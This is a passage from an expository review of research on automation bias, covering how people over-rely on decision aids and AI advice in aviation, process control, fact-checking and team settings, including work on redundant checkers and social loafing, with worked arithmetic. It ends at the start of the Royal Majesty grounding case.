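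Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested a different kind of failure, in which the aid gives no alarm. During training, half of the participants experienced the aid missing two of ten faults, while the rest were only told that it could fail. All participants then worked with it for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the participants who had only been told about failures, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. Three faults later, the aid missed another, which 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked. Experiencing a single miss on the job was apparently about as effective as experiencing misses in training.

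For the final fault, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of all participants followed it. Training with missed alarms made no difference. It had taught participants to watch for faults while the aid was silent, but not to question what the aid told them. Bahner and colleagues regard this as a reasonable way to trust a machine, since one unreliable function does not mean that the others are unreliable. But it makes training difficult, because trainers have to include every type of failure they want people to catch, and they cannot include failures nobody has foreseen, such as a new fault in a physician's AI adviser.

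Verbal training seems to have a weaker effect. In Skitka's second experiment, which compared people working alone and in pairs, students who learned about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to the screen significantly reduced either type of error.

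Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), ran a larger test, with 88 students, of how seeing an aid fail affects later use of it. Half of the students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In both groups, the aid then made a wrong diagnosis after five or 20 correct ones. Nine of the 44 students with no earlier failure followed it (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (4.5%). Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. As their trust returned, these students kept opening about 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the other students.

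This supports only part of the feedback loop. People checked more after a failure, as the model implies, but they did not check less after a longer run of success. Among the students with no earlier failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The groups are small, and two hours may be too short for checking habits to decay. The task also differs from the one in the 1993 experiment, where participants had to notice failures without an alert. The Berlin aid announced a fault and offered a diagnosis, which reminded people to check.

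Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed, as the attentional explanation would suggest, but the other five had. When the researchers asked these five what the readings had shown, only one could report the contradiction, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway. Three others said the nitrogen flow was normal, although their screens had shown it far below normal. In a similar case on a hospital ward, a computer log would show that all five had checked the readings.

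## Experiments comparing recommendations with displays of evidence

All participants in the Berlin experiments could check the same readings behind the same kind of diagnosis, so the results can't show how much the design of the aid mattered. Crocoll and Coury's *Status or recommendation* (1990) varied what the aid displayed. Participants identified aircraft with an imperfect aid that showed some of them the status of each aircraft, some a recommended action, some both and some neither. When the aid was accurate, every form of it helped. When it was wrong, performance suffered more among people who saw only recommendations than among those who saw only the status.

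### Ice on the wing or the tail

Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, and the two stalls need nearly opposite responses. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling the nose up and raising the flaps. The correct response to one can make the other worse, so the pilot needs to know where the ice is. Pilots can't always see the tailplane, but in a survey of regional airline pilots by Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, 93% of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it.

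Sarter and Schroeder tested two displays designed to help pilots deal with icing. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that told them how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had none. The aids were right 70% of the time.

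Pilots handled the ice better than the group without an aid when either display was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information hurt performance most with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, report that pilots stalled on 30% of approaches without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. These figures do not separate the two displays.

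At 70% reliability, a rough estimate of the average stall rate with an aid is 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%, which is worse than the 30% without one. The two rates would be equal at a reliability of about 83%, if pilots kept responding to the aid in the same way.

The status display also misled pilots. Software infers a status such as "ice on the tail" from sensor data, and a pilot who believes it when the ice is on the wing will choose the wrong recovery. A status display lets the pilot choose the recovery, but it doesn't show any errors in the steps before that choice.

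### Adding a recommendation to the same map

A command display differs from a status display in two ways, because it adds a recommendation and removes evidence. An experiment in Delft separated these changes by keeping the evidence on the screen. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, had eight helicopter pilots fly between targets in a simulator while avoiding circles of bad weather and watching their fuel. Each pilot used three displays:

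- The baseline display was a map with the helicopter, the targets and the weather.
- The advisory display was the same map with a recommended route drawn on it. The software picked the shortest safe route with no more than one turn.
- The constraint-based display was the same map with all the safe turning points shaded and a set of ellipses around the direct path. The pilot chose where to turn.

The ellipses show how much distance a detour adds. If the helicopter is at one focus and the target at the other, turning anywhere on a given ellipse adds the same distance to the trip, because the distances from any point on an ellipse to its two foci add up to the same total. The innermost ellipse added one kilometre, the next added two, and so on.

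The researchers then created two situations that the software could not handle. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two areas of weather, but the software never evaluated that route because it needed two turns. In the other, a new area of weather appeared on the map, but the software did not account for it and recommended a route straight through it. The new weather always moved the shortest route to the other side of the obstacle.

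| Pilots who chose the best route | Baseline | Advisory | Constraint-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two areas of weather | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New weather that the software ignored | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Both situations | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The advisory display showed everything on the baseline display, so pilots who used it lost no evidence. All eight pilots found the gap on the baseline display, but six missed it when the display also showed a recommended route. In this small sample, the difference was statistically significant for the gap but not for the new weather.

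None of the pilots followed the recommended route into bad weather. When the new weather appeared, half of them kept to the recommended direction and added a detour to avoid it, which made their route longer than necessary. The experiment therefore shows that a recommendation can stop experienced people from finding a better option, but it is weaker evidence that they will follow one that is visibly unsafe.

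The pilots preferred the advisory display and rated it highly even when the new weather made its advice wrong. Friesen and colleagues suggest that helicopter pilots, who have both hands on the controls, may welcome even a flawed route as a starting point. Some pilots may also have had no reason to blame the display because they never noticed what it had hidden.

The preference was partly justified. On the courses without new weather, pilots had to predict whether their fuel would last to the end. They were too optimistic in four of 14 predictions with the baseline display and five of 14 with the constraint-based display, but never with the advisory display, which showed the extra distance to each target. Pilots chose no better routes with the constraint-based display than with the plain map. They found the constraint-based display hard to learn and had little time to practise.

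### Factors missing from every display

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar comparison, in which 32 professional airline pilots had to choose an alternative airport after an emergency. All the pilots had a table of nearby airports with the weather, the runways and the fuel that would remain. Some also had up to three recommended airports. Others had "continuous support", which highlighted possible problems at each airport throughout the flight but recommended nothing. A third group had both, and the baseline group had only the table.

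One of the three scenarios tested whether pilots would rely too much on the system. A power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But every other flight to Hamburg would also have to divert, so Hanover might fill up. The software did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told pilots that it used only the information in the table. Zhang and colleagues found that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the system's limits. All eight pilots who had only recommendations came up with options of their own, but five also considered the first few airports in the table, which were the recommended ones. Only one baseline pilot considered the first few, which in that group's table were the closest.

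None of the displays showed how busy Hanover was, so every pilot had to think of that problem unaided. A recommendation might make pilots less likely to think of it by narrowing the question from "where should we go?" to "is there anything wrong with Hanover?", when the table showed nothing wrong with Hanover.

Choosing Hanover was not clearly a mistake, though. Pilots who asked what their airline wanted learned that it would accept Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most diversions have no single right answer. Their results also suggest that recommendations can be useful. Pilots decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations, and some reached their own decision first and used the recommendation to confirm it.

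### Showing evidence without a verdict

If a recommendation can distract people from evidence they already have, designers could show the software's evidence and leave out its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their AI system checked sentences written by another AI. It searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers recruited people online to rate the same sentences and divided them into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the system's output.

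The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the system had low confidence. The system was right about only 60.5% of them, while people without help were right about 69%. Showing people search results and selected quotations, without the system's reasoning or verdict, raised their accuracy to 73.3%. No other form of help made a significant difference to overall accuracy.

Part of the explanation is that the effect of the help depended on whether the system had reached the right verdict on a sentence. When it was right, people who saw only the search results and quotations were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, which is not a significant difference. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time when the system was right, but did significantly worse than people without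 help when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

People who saw the verdict alone, without the evidence or reasoning, did not do significantly worse than the unaided group when it was wrong. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to fix a recommendation-only display by adding supporting material. A wrong verdict with plausible quotations and an argument may be more persuasive than a wrong verdict by itself. (The result for the verdict alone was close to significant, however, so the contrast is not a firm one.)

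The system selected the quotations, so people who saw no verdict could still rely on its choice of sources. Search results without selected quotations did not help. The benefit of quotations also disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the low-confidence sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with a verdict and confidence score made people less accurate.

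Following wrong advice does not always leave people worse off, though. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw an AI model's top two answers to difficult questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, they adopted its suggestion 61% of the time, but they were no less accurate than people without help, probably because the questions were hard for everyone. Even people who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 28.9% of the time.

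Wrong advice does the most harm where people would have succeeded without it, as with the gap in the weather that every pilot found on the plain map. Counting how often people follow wrong advice doesn't show whether they would have succeeded without it, so a test also needs an unaided group facing the same cases.

### Routine work and breakdowns

Single experiments with eight or 27 pilots provide limited evidence, so Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They examined what happens as machines take over more of a task, either by doing more within one stage or by moving on to a later stage, such as from analysing information to choosing an action. They found that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. This pattern is known as the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller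 trees fall harder.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by how much automation they had and once by how well people performed, and counted two conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is +1 if performance improved with every increase in automation and −1 if it declined with every increase.

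The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance, over 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after a failure, over nine. In the six experiments that compared help with analysis to help with choosing an action, the correlations were stronger, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. This is the step from a status display to a recommendation, so the result seems to strongly support showing evidence without a recommendation.

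The −0.90 should be interpreted cautiously because only two of the six experiments appear to have contributed to it, both from the Berlin group. "Failure" also meant that the automation stopped working altogether and people had to do the task by hand, rather than that it gave wrong advice. A nurse whose dose calculator goes blank knows that she has a problem, unlike a nurse whose calculator shows the wrong dose. The meta-analysis counted errors caused by wrong advice under a different heading, situation awareness, where the overall correlation was −0.29. Because the method uses ranks, none of these numbers measures how large the gains or losses were.

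Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same effect among licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed procedures with different amounts of computer help. With more automation, they performed no worse after a failure and were more aware of the situation.

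Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had simulated a failure in the plant rather than in the automation. A valve would not close, but the computerised procedures kept working and might well have made the broken valve easier to deal with. They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, that it may have had too few crews to detect an effect, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack pattern.

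The objection about the valve seems right, and it applies to any test of a decision aid, because researchers have to make the aid fail as well as the equipment or patient it monitors. But even if we reject this experiment, the student experiments are still not evidence about expert crews. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked professionals in complex, realistic settings and that the question remains open.

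### The same accuracy with different errors

Two displays can lead to the same number of errors but different kinds. A radiologist who often reports tumours and one who rarely does might both be right 75% of the time, but the first would raise more false alarms and the second would miss more tumours. Signal detection theory describes such cases with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell the two possibilities apart, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before they answer "yes".

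Both come from the hit rate H, the share of real cases in which the person answers "yes", and the false-alarm rate F, the share of empty cases in which the person also answers "yes". The function Z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so Z(0.5) = 0. Sensitivity and criterion are then:

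d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Suppose someone detects 80% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 30% of empty ones. Then Z(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and Z(0.3) ≈ −0.52, which gives

d' = 0.84 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.37 (1.366 before rounding)

c = −0.5 × (0.84 − 0.52) ≈ −0.16

A negative criterion means that the person leans towards answering "yes". A second person who detects 70% of real cases and raises false alarms in 20% of empty ones has the same sensitivity, 1.37, but a criterion of +0.16. If half of the cases are real, each person is right 75% of the time, but the first raises more false alarms and misses fewer real cases.

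Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare five ways of helping people with word puzzles. Participants saw 16 words and decided whether a particular theme was present among them. The puzzles included words that suggested false themes. Participants practised on ten puzzles with feedback, then did ten more without it. The help came from answers that the language model GPT-4 had produced in advance, which the researchers calibrated to be right 70% of the time.

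The 290 participants, recruited online in the UK, were randomly assigned to one of five groups. The control group had no help. Three groups saw a recommendation. One saw it alone, one saw it with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one saw it with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, an approach called hypothesis-driven support.

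Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the control group's criterion, which was very cautious at 1.16, and how far each kind of help shifted it.

| Help | Change in criterion | Resulting criterion |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.16 |
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.97 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 | 0.82 |
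| Recommendation and exploration tools | −0.21 | 0.95 |
| Exploration tools only | −0.09 (not significant) | 1.07 |

All three groups with recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme, and the group with an added explanation needed the least. This fits the fact-checking experiment, in which fuller displays were also more persuasive. The criterion for accepting a theme also fell between practice and testing in the groups that saw a recommendation alone or with an explanation, but it did not fall significantly in the control group or the group without recommendations.

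### Is a lower threshold a mistake?

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and recommend designs that keep people's standards of evidence stable. Their example is a forensic analyst who needs less evidence to identify a suspect when software recommends a match. A lower standard would be alarming in that case because a false match could put an innocent person in prison. But keeping a standard stable is only useful if the original standard was a good one.

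The control group's threshold may have been too high. For example, if sensitivity were 1 and 50 of 100 puzzles contained the theme, someone with a criterion of 1.16 would miss about 37 themes and raise about two false alarms. Someone with a criterion of 0.82 would miss about 31 and raise about five false alarms. The second person, though "biased", would make about 36 errors in total, compared with roughly 40 for the first.

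Which threshold is best depends on how common real cases are and how costly each error is. If p is the share of cases that are real, the best criterion is

c = (1/d') × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

When half of the cases are real and both errors are equally bad, the expression in brackets is 1, so the best criterion is 0. All five groups had criteria well above 0. With a sensitivity of 1, a criterion of 1.16 would be best if a false alarm were about 3.2 times as bad as a miss, and 0.82 if it were about 2.3 times as bad. Such high criteria might suit a forensic laboratory, but in a cancer screening programme a miss is usually the worse error, and lowering the criterion could save lives.

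People should also respond to informative advice. If an adviser is right 70% of the time, its "yes" is a reason to accept a theme on weaker evidence of one's own, and its "no" is a reason to require stronger evidence. An average over both kinds of advice cannot show whether participants adjusted sensibly. They may have copied some of the language model's answers and so picked up some of its tendency to report themes.

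So the lower threshold is not in itself an error. The greater worry is that it may have moved without anyone choosing it, and that someone who checked only accuracy would not have noticed. A hospital that introduces a new display could measure misses and false alarms separately, decide which it can better tolerate, and check whether the display has shifted staff toward that kind of error.

Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but not a different criterion. Their evidence only weakly supports this conclusion, because the participants were members of the public doing puzzles. Having similar criteria overall also does not show that recommendations shift the criteria of experts and novices by the same amount.

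### When a bare recommendation is the better display

Examining evidence can take longer than following a recommendation. In the puzzle experiment, people with only a recommendation took an average of 28.9 seconds per decision, while people with exploration tools and no recommendation took 48.5 seconds and were no more accurate. Twenty extra seconds hardly matter when choosing a treatment for next week, but the pilot of a stalling aircraft does not have that long. Bragg and colleagues conclude that a command display may be preferable when pilots must respond at once, even if it is sometimes wrong. They favour a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences. These two rules conflict when a pilot must respond at once and a mistake would be very serious, as in a stall close to the ground.

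If an aid is reliable enough, showing its recommendations can improve results even when people often follow its errors. At the stall rates in the icing experiment, an aid that was right 99% of the time would reduce stalls from 30% to about 19%, even if pilots stalled on 89% of the approaches where it was wrong. The fact-checking system judged 87.7% of all the sentences in the study correctly, compared with 75.1% for people without help. Most people would have done better to copy its verdict than to check for themselves. People beat the system on the low-confidence sentences, but these made up only about 15% of the total. A designer who can identify such cases in advance could show only evidence for them and a verdict for the rest.

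Recommendations also have an advantage when several people must act together. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, and both crews can see this on their displays. Each crew can climb or descend, and either is safe if the other crew does the opposite. If each picks at random, they make the same choice half the time. More evidence does not help, because the situation looks the same to both crews. Collision-avoidance systems coordinate their commands so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. This works only if both crews obey. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002 after one crew did not follow its command.

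## Why a second checker often misses the same error

Hospitals, airlines and power plants often have a second person check important work. If each checker misses 10% of errors, only 1% should get past both. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, make the same calculation for two machine parts that each fail one time in ten. They point out that it holds only if the parts are independent, and that people who know about each other don't work independently.

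### The arithmetic of joint misses

Let p be the share of errors that each checker misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same errors. Then:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each checker misses 10% of errors (p = 0.1) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), the probability that both miss an error is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. So 5.5% of errors escape both checkers, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. These values are only illustrative, but a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise. Suppose the second checker accepts the first one's verdict half the time and checks properly the other half. Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 100. The second accepts 50 of those on trust and checks the other 50, missing five, so 55 get through.

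Two careful people who never speak to each other can also fail together, if the display gives no sign of the error. Let h be the share of errors that leave no trace on the display, and suppose that n people each miss a share p of the remaining errors, independently of one another. Then:

P(all miss) = h + (1 − h)pⁿ

The table shows the result for p = 0.2, again with illustrative values.

| Number of checkers | 30% of errors leave no trace | 5% of errors leave no trace |
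|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0% missed | 24.0% missed |
| 2 | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 30.0% | 5.0% |

Adding checkers can't reduce the share of missed errors below h. In this example, one person with the more informative display misses fewer errors than any number of people with the less informative one.

Hidden errors can also make independent checkers look as if they are copying each other. When h is 0.3, each checker misses 44% of all errors. If their misses were unrelated, two checkers would both miss about 19% of errors. Instead, they both miss 32.8%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 in the first formula. A manager who noticed this might tell them to work more independently, even though they already work independently.

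In practice, h depends on the checker as well as the display. A pharmacist who knows the dosing rule may spot an overdose that a colleague cannot, so a second checker with different knowledge or access to another source may lower h.

### Pairs with accurate gauges

Skitka's second experiment for NASA tested the case where h is zero, because every fault was visible. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, using the same flight simulation and the same kind of imperfect aid as in the first experiment. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map, and also had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to do in place of a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. The experimenters told everyone that the gauges and map were always accurate.

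On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals in either kind of error, and having a partner helped no more than the prompt to "Verify" did.

If the co-pilot had been an independent check, the benefit should have been large. Someone who misses 1.85 of six events misses about 31%, so two independent observers with that miss rate would both miss about 9.5%, or 0.57 of six. An experiment of this size would probably have detected such a gain, though it could have failed to detect a small one.

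Seeing the evidence may not be enough for a team to catch an error. Both students in each pair could see gauges they knew to be right, yet pairs followed the aid about as often as individuals did. But the co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, and in the 1993 experiment people monitored automation well when they had no other task. A co-pilot who noticed a problem also had to tell the pilot before the gauge reset itself. A second person with no other duties, like the evaluator on some Navy ships, might have caught more errors.

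In a parallel NASA study, professional crews made the same kinds of error. The study included no pilots working alone, so it cannot show whether having a second pilot helped.

### Leaving it to the other person

A partner can also make each person try less hard, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. But people often do better at simple, familiar tasks when others are present.

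People can loaf for sensible reasons. In the earlier example of a dose calculator that is wrong once in 100 times, a $5 check saved an average of $8. If a colleague has already checked the dose and catches 80% of errors, the chance that it is still wrong is only about one in 500. A second check then saves about $1.60, which is less than its $5 cost. But each nurse may reason this way about the other, so that neither checks.

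Cymek and colleagues tested for social loafing among 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Participants had to order chemicals and change coolant while supervising an automated process. The automation showed a diagnosis and its planned action 144 times, and participants could verify each diagnosis by clicking on two readings. Half the participants believed that a crewmate behind a partition was supervising the same process and that only the team's result would count.

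People who worked alone fully checked about 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, compared with 85 for people with a crewmate. Two crewmates together checked 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one of them had checked, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

If both crewmates had checked independently and as often as people working alone, they would have covered about 137. Judging by these averages, loafing eliminated roughly half of the pairs' expected gain. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the gain completely. Their data are compatible with that conclusion but do not establish it, because a real improvement of 13 checks could easily go undetected in an experiment with 36 people.

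The automation in that experiment never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two later experiments in which Cymek measured how many failures people caught. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together found no more failures than one person working alone. When partners expected individual feedback, each monitored about as well as a person working alone, and teams had an advantage.

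In many workplaces, two people check the same work one after the other, so the second can see how good the first one is. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which pairs checked the quality of chemical products in this way. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

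The 2023 paper also reports a test of the same arrangement with a robot as the first checker. Forty-two students searched for defects in images of circuit boards, using a mouse to uncover each image bit by bit. Some worked alone, while others double-checked boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The robot's marks were correct until the last quarter of the session, when it missed five defects. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone.

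Both groups had uncovered almost all of every board, so a supervisor who counted completed checks would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers suspect that the students teamed with the robot looked less attentively. Practice could also explain some of the difference, because the students working alone had already had to find dozens of defects themselves.

Adding more people may make loafing worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Teams of two or three would then do better than one person, but larger teams would eventually do worse. For example, if one person catches 90% of errors and each added person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two people together catch about 94%, but five catch only 83%.

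### When groups discuss the advice

The people in Cymek's 2016 experiment were not allowed to talk, so it left out much of what a real team does. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, let groups discuss the advice they received. They asked 93 individuals and 92 groups of two or three to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw each defendant's basic details, criminal record and current charge, and a prediction from COMPAS, a risk-assessment program that several US states have used. Each group had to agree on an answer in a chat room.

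| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct predictions | 63% | 76% |
| Followed wrong predictions | 53% | 68% |
| Correct overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the program more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and the two did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Individuals followed correct predictions 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 8 points for groups. Discussion seems to have made people more willing to accept the advice without making them better at judging it.

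The chat logs suggest some reasons. Some groups began by saying whether they agreed with the program, and others used it to settle arguments. One participant, whose group could not agree, wrote "let's just go with the machine". The chat room's design may have encouraged this, because the first message was always the program's prediction.

Groups did have one clear advantage, a smaller racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Groups whose members judged the cases in more varied ways relied less on the program but were no more accurate.

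People who predict whether a defendant will reoffend have little evidence for correcting each other, since nothing in his file can prove that he will. In a logic puzzle, however, one person can show the others exactly why an answer is wrong. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 19 such puzzles to 46 students, who worked individually or in teams of four. A simulated AI assistant offered answers with explanations, and 13 of its answers were right.

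Wrong answers misled the teams less than the individuals. The teams ended with 75% to 79% of the puzzles correct, compared with 69% for individuals with the same assistant. This fits the idea that discussion helps most when people can demonstrate an error, but there were only a handful of teams, and the two experiments differ in many other ways.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child-protection teams, mostly of four to six workers, benefited from an algorithm. Discussion may have helped here too. The researchers saw team members encourage one another to keep using the algorithm, but they could not compare the teams with individuals, and they found no sign that larger teams gained more efficiency from it.

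### One assistant or several

Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, compared three ways of programming with an AI assistant in a study of ten pairs of computer science students. Each student worked with a partner and a shared assistant, with a partner and a personal assistant, and alone with an assistant.

The students used less AI-generated code when they had a partner, and least when they shared the assistant. They said they used the assistant more responsibly because they knew their partner was watching. This is the reverse of social loafing, and it resembles the effect of individual feedback in Cymek's experiments, where people also expected someone to see what they personally had done.

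But using less AI-generated code is an improvement only if the code is bad or, as here, the aim is to learn. The comparison does not show that pairs sharing an assistant catch more of its mistakes.

There is less evidence about private assistants in working teams. Opinionated AI models can shift their users' views, and *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) draws on this finding to hypothesize that private sessions could change how well a team stays aligned.

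Private sessions with an AI system could also make people's judgments too similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes a single AI system that many people consult privately as a new form of social influence. Suppose three colleagues each ask the same model about a dose and get the same wrong answer. When they meet, they may take their agreement as confirmation, although all three answers came from the same model. This common-cause error is harder to notice than open copying because nobody sees the others consult the model.

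### Sharing observations and sharing conclusions

A second person is of little use unless the team shares something. Colleagues can compare an observation, such as a weight or a bearing, with what they already know, but a conclusion, such as "the dose is fine", mostly gives them something to agree with. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites research in which merely seeing other people's predictions made a group's predictions less diverse and its combined judgment less accurate. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains the loss of accuracy: random errors tend to cancel when people combine independent opinions, but pressure to conform can let the majority view dominate.

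People who share a conclusion can also fail to mention what only they know. Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of students choose among candidates for student president, and divided the information so that the best candidate looked best only to someone who had all of it. The groups usually chose somebody else. Stasser and Titus argued that discussion tends to dwell on information that everyone already has and that supports what members already prefer.

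Encouraging people to speak up may not be enough to solve this. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event. Each member had only some of the relevant facts. Groups had either no help, a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator or a language model facilitator. The language model drew in the least active members, and the groups shared more information, but neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

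Showing people the intermediate observations might work better than asking them generally to share what they know, because they can see which part of their knowledge matters. The husband in the dose example would probably not think to mention his wife's weight when discussing her medication unless he saw the wrong figure on a chart.

But a shared observation can be wrong, as was the weight the nurses used to verify the alteplase dose. To discover the error, someone needs to check a separate source, such as another sensor or the patient.

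Keeping conclusions separate can make decisions more accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of working with AI, using ten existing datasets on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The alternative was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average, though it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

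The alternative was worse at stopping the AI's errors, however. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. In the usual arrangement, people whose own first answer was right kept it despite wrong advice 80% of the time. The second person had not seen the AI's answer, so they could not have copied it. Presumably, many of the cases that the AI got wrong were also hard for people. The alternative did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and a second person was much more likely to support its correct answers than someone who had already disagreed with it.

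The alternative also gives no protection when the first person and the AI make the same mistake, because their agreement ends the check. A hospital that mainly fears rare, serious errors might therefore prefer to have a second person review some of the cases where the first person and the AI agree.

A team can try to get both benefits by sharing the observations first, having everyone record a conclusion, and then comparing conclusions. Some of the puzzle teams that Natali and colleagues studied worked in roughly this order. Every student saw the puzzle and answered privately, then the team agreed on an answer before seeing the assistant's. These teams relied on the assistant less than teams that saw its answer before their discussion, but they were no more accurate. They had only one minute to consider the assistant's answer, while the other teams had two minutes to discuss the puzzle after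 seeing it.

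## Four cases in which a disagreement went unseen

Comparing observations helps a team only if the observations come from different sources. On the ships Royal Majesty and Rosco Poplar, officers looked at several displays that agreed because a single faulty receiver on each ship supplied them all. In the Überlingen case in Germany, an air traffic controller contradicted a cockpit command he could not see. On Lion Air flight 610, two sensors disagreed by 21 degrees, but the pilots got no message about it. Official investigators reconstructed all four cases, often to the second, so their reports show in unusual detail who could see what.

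### Royal Majesty, 1995

Shortly after noon on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The following evening it ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes the voyage.

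About an hour into the voyage, the receiver lost its satellite signals because the cable to the GPS antenna had separated. It switched to dead reckoning, using the ship's compass and speed log. This did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship west. The error grew for about 33 hours, at an average of half a mile an hour.

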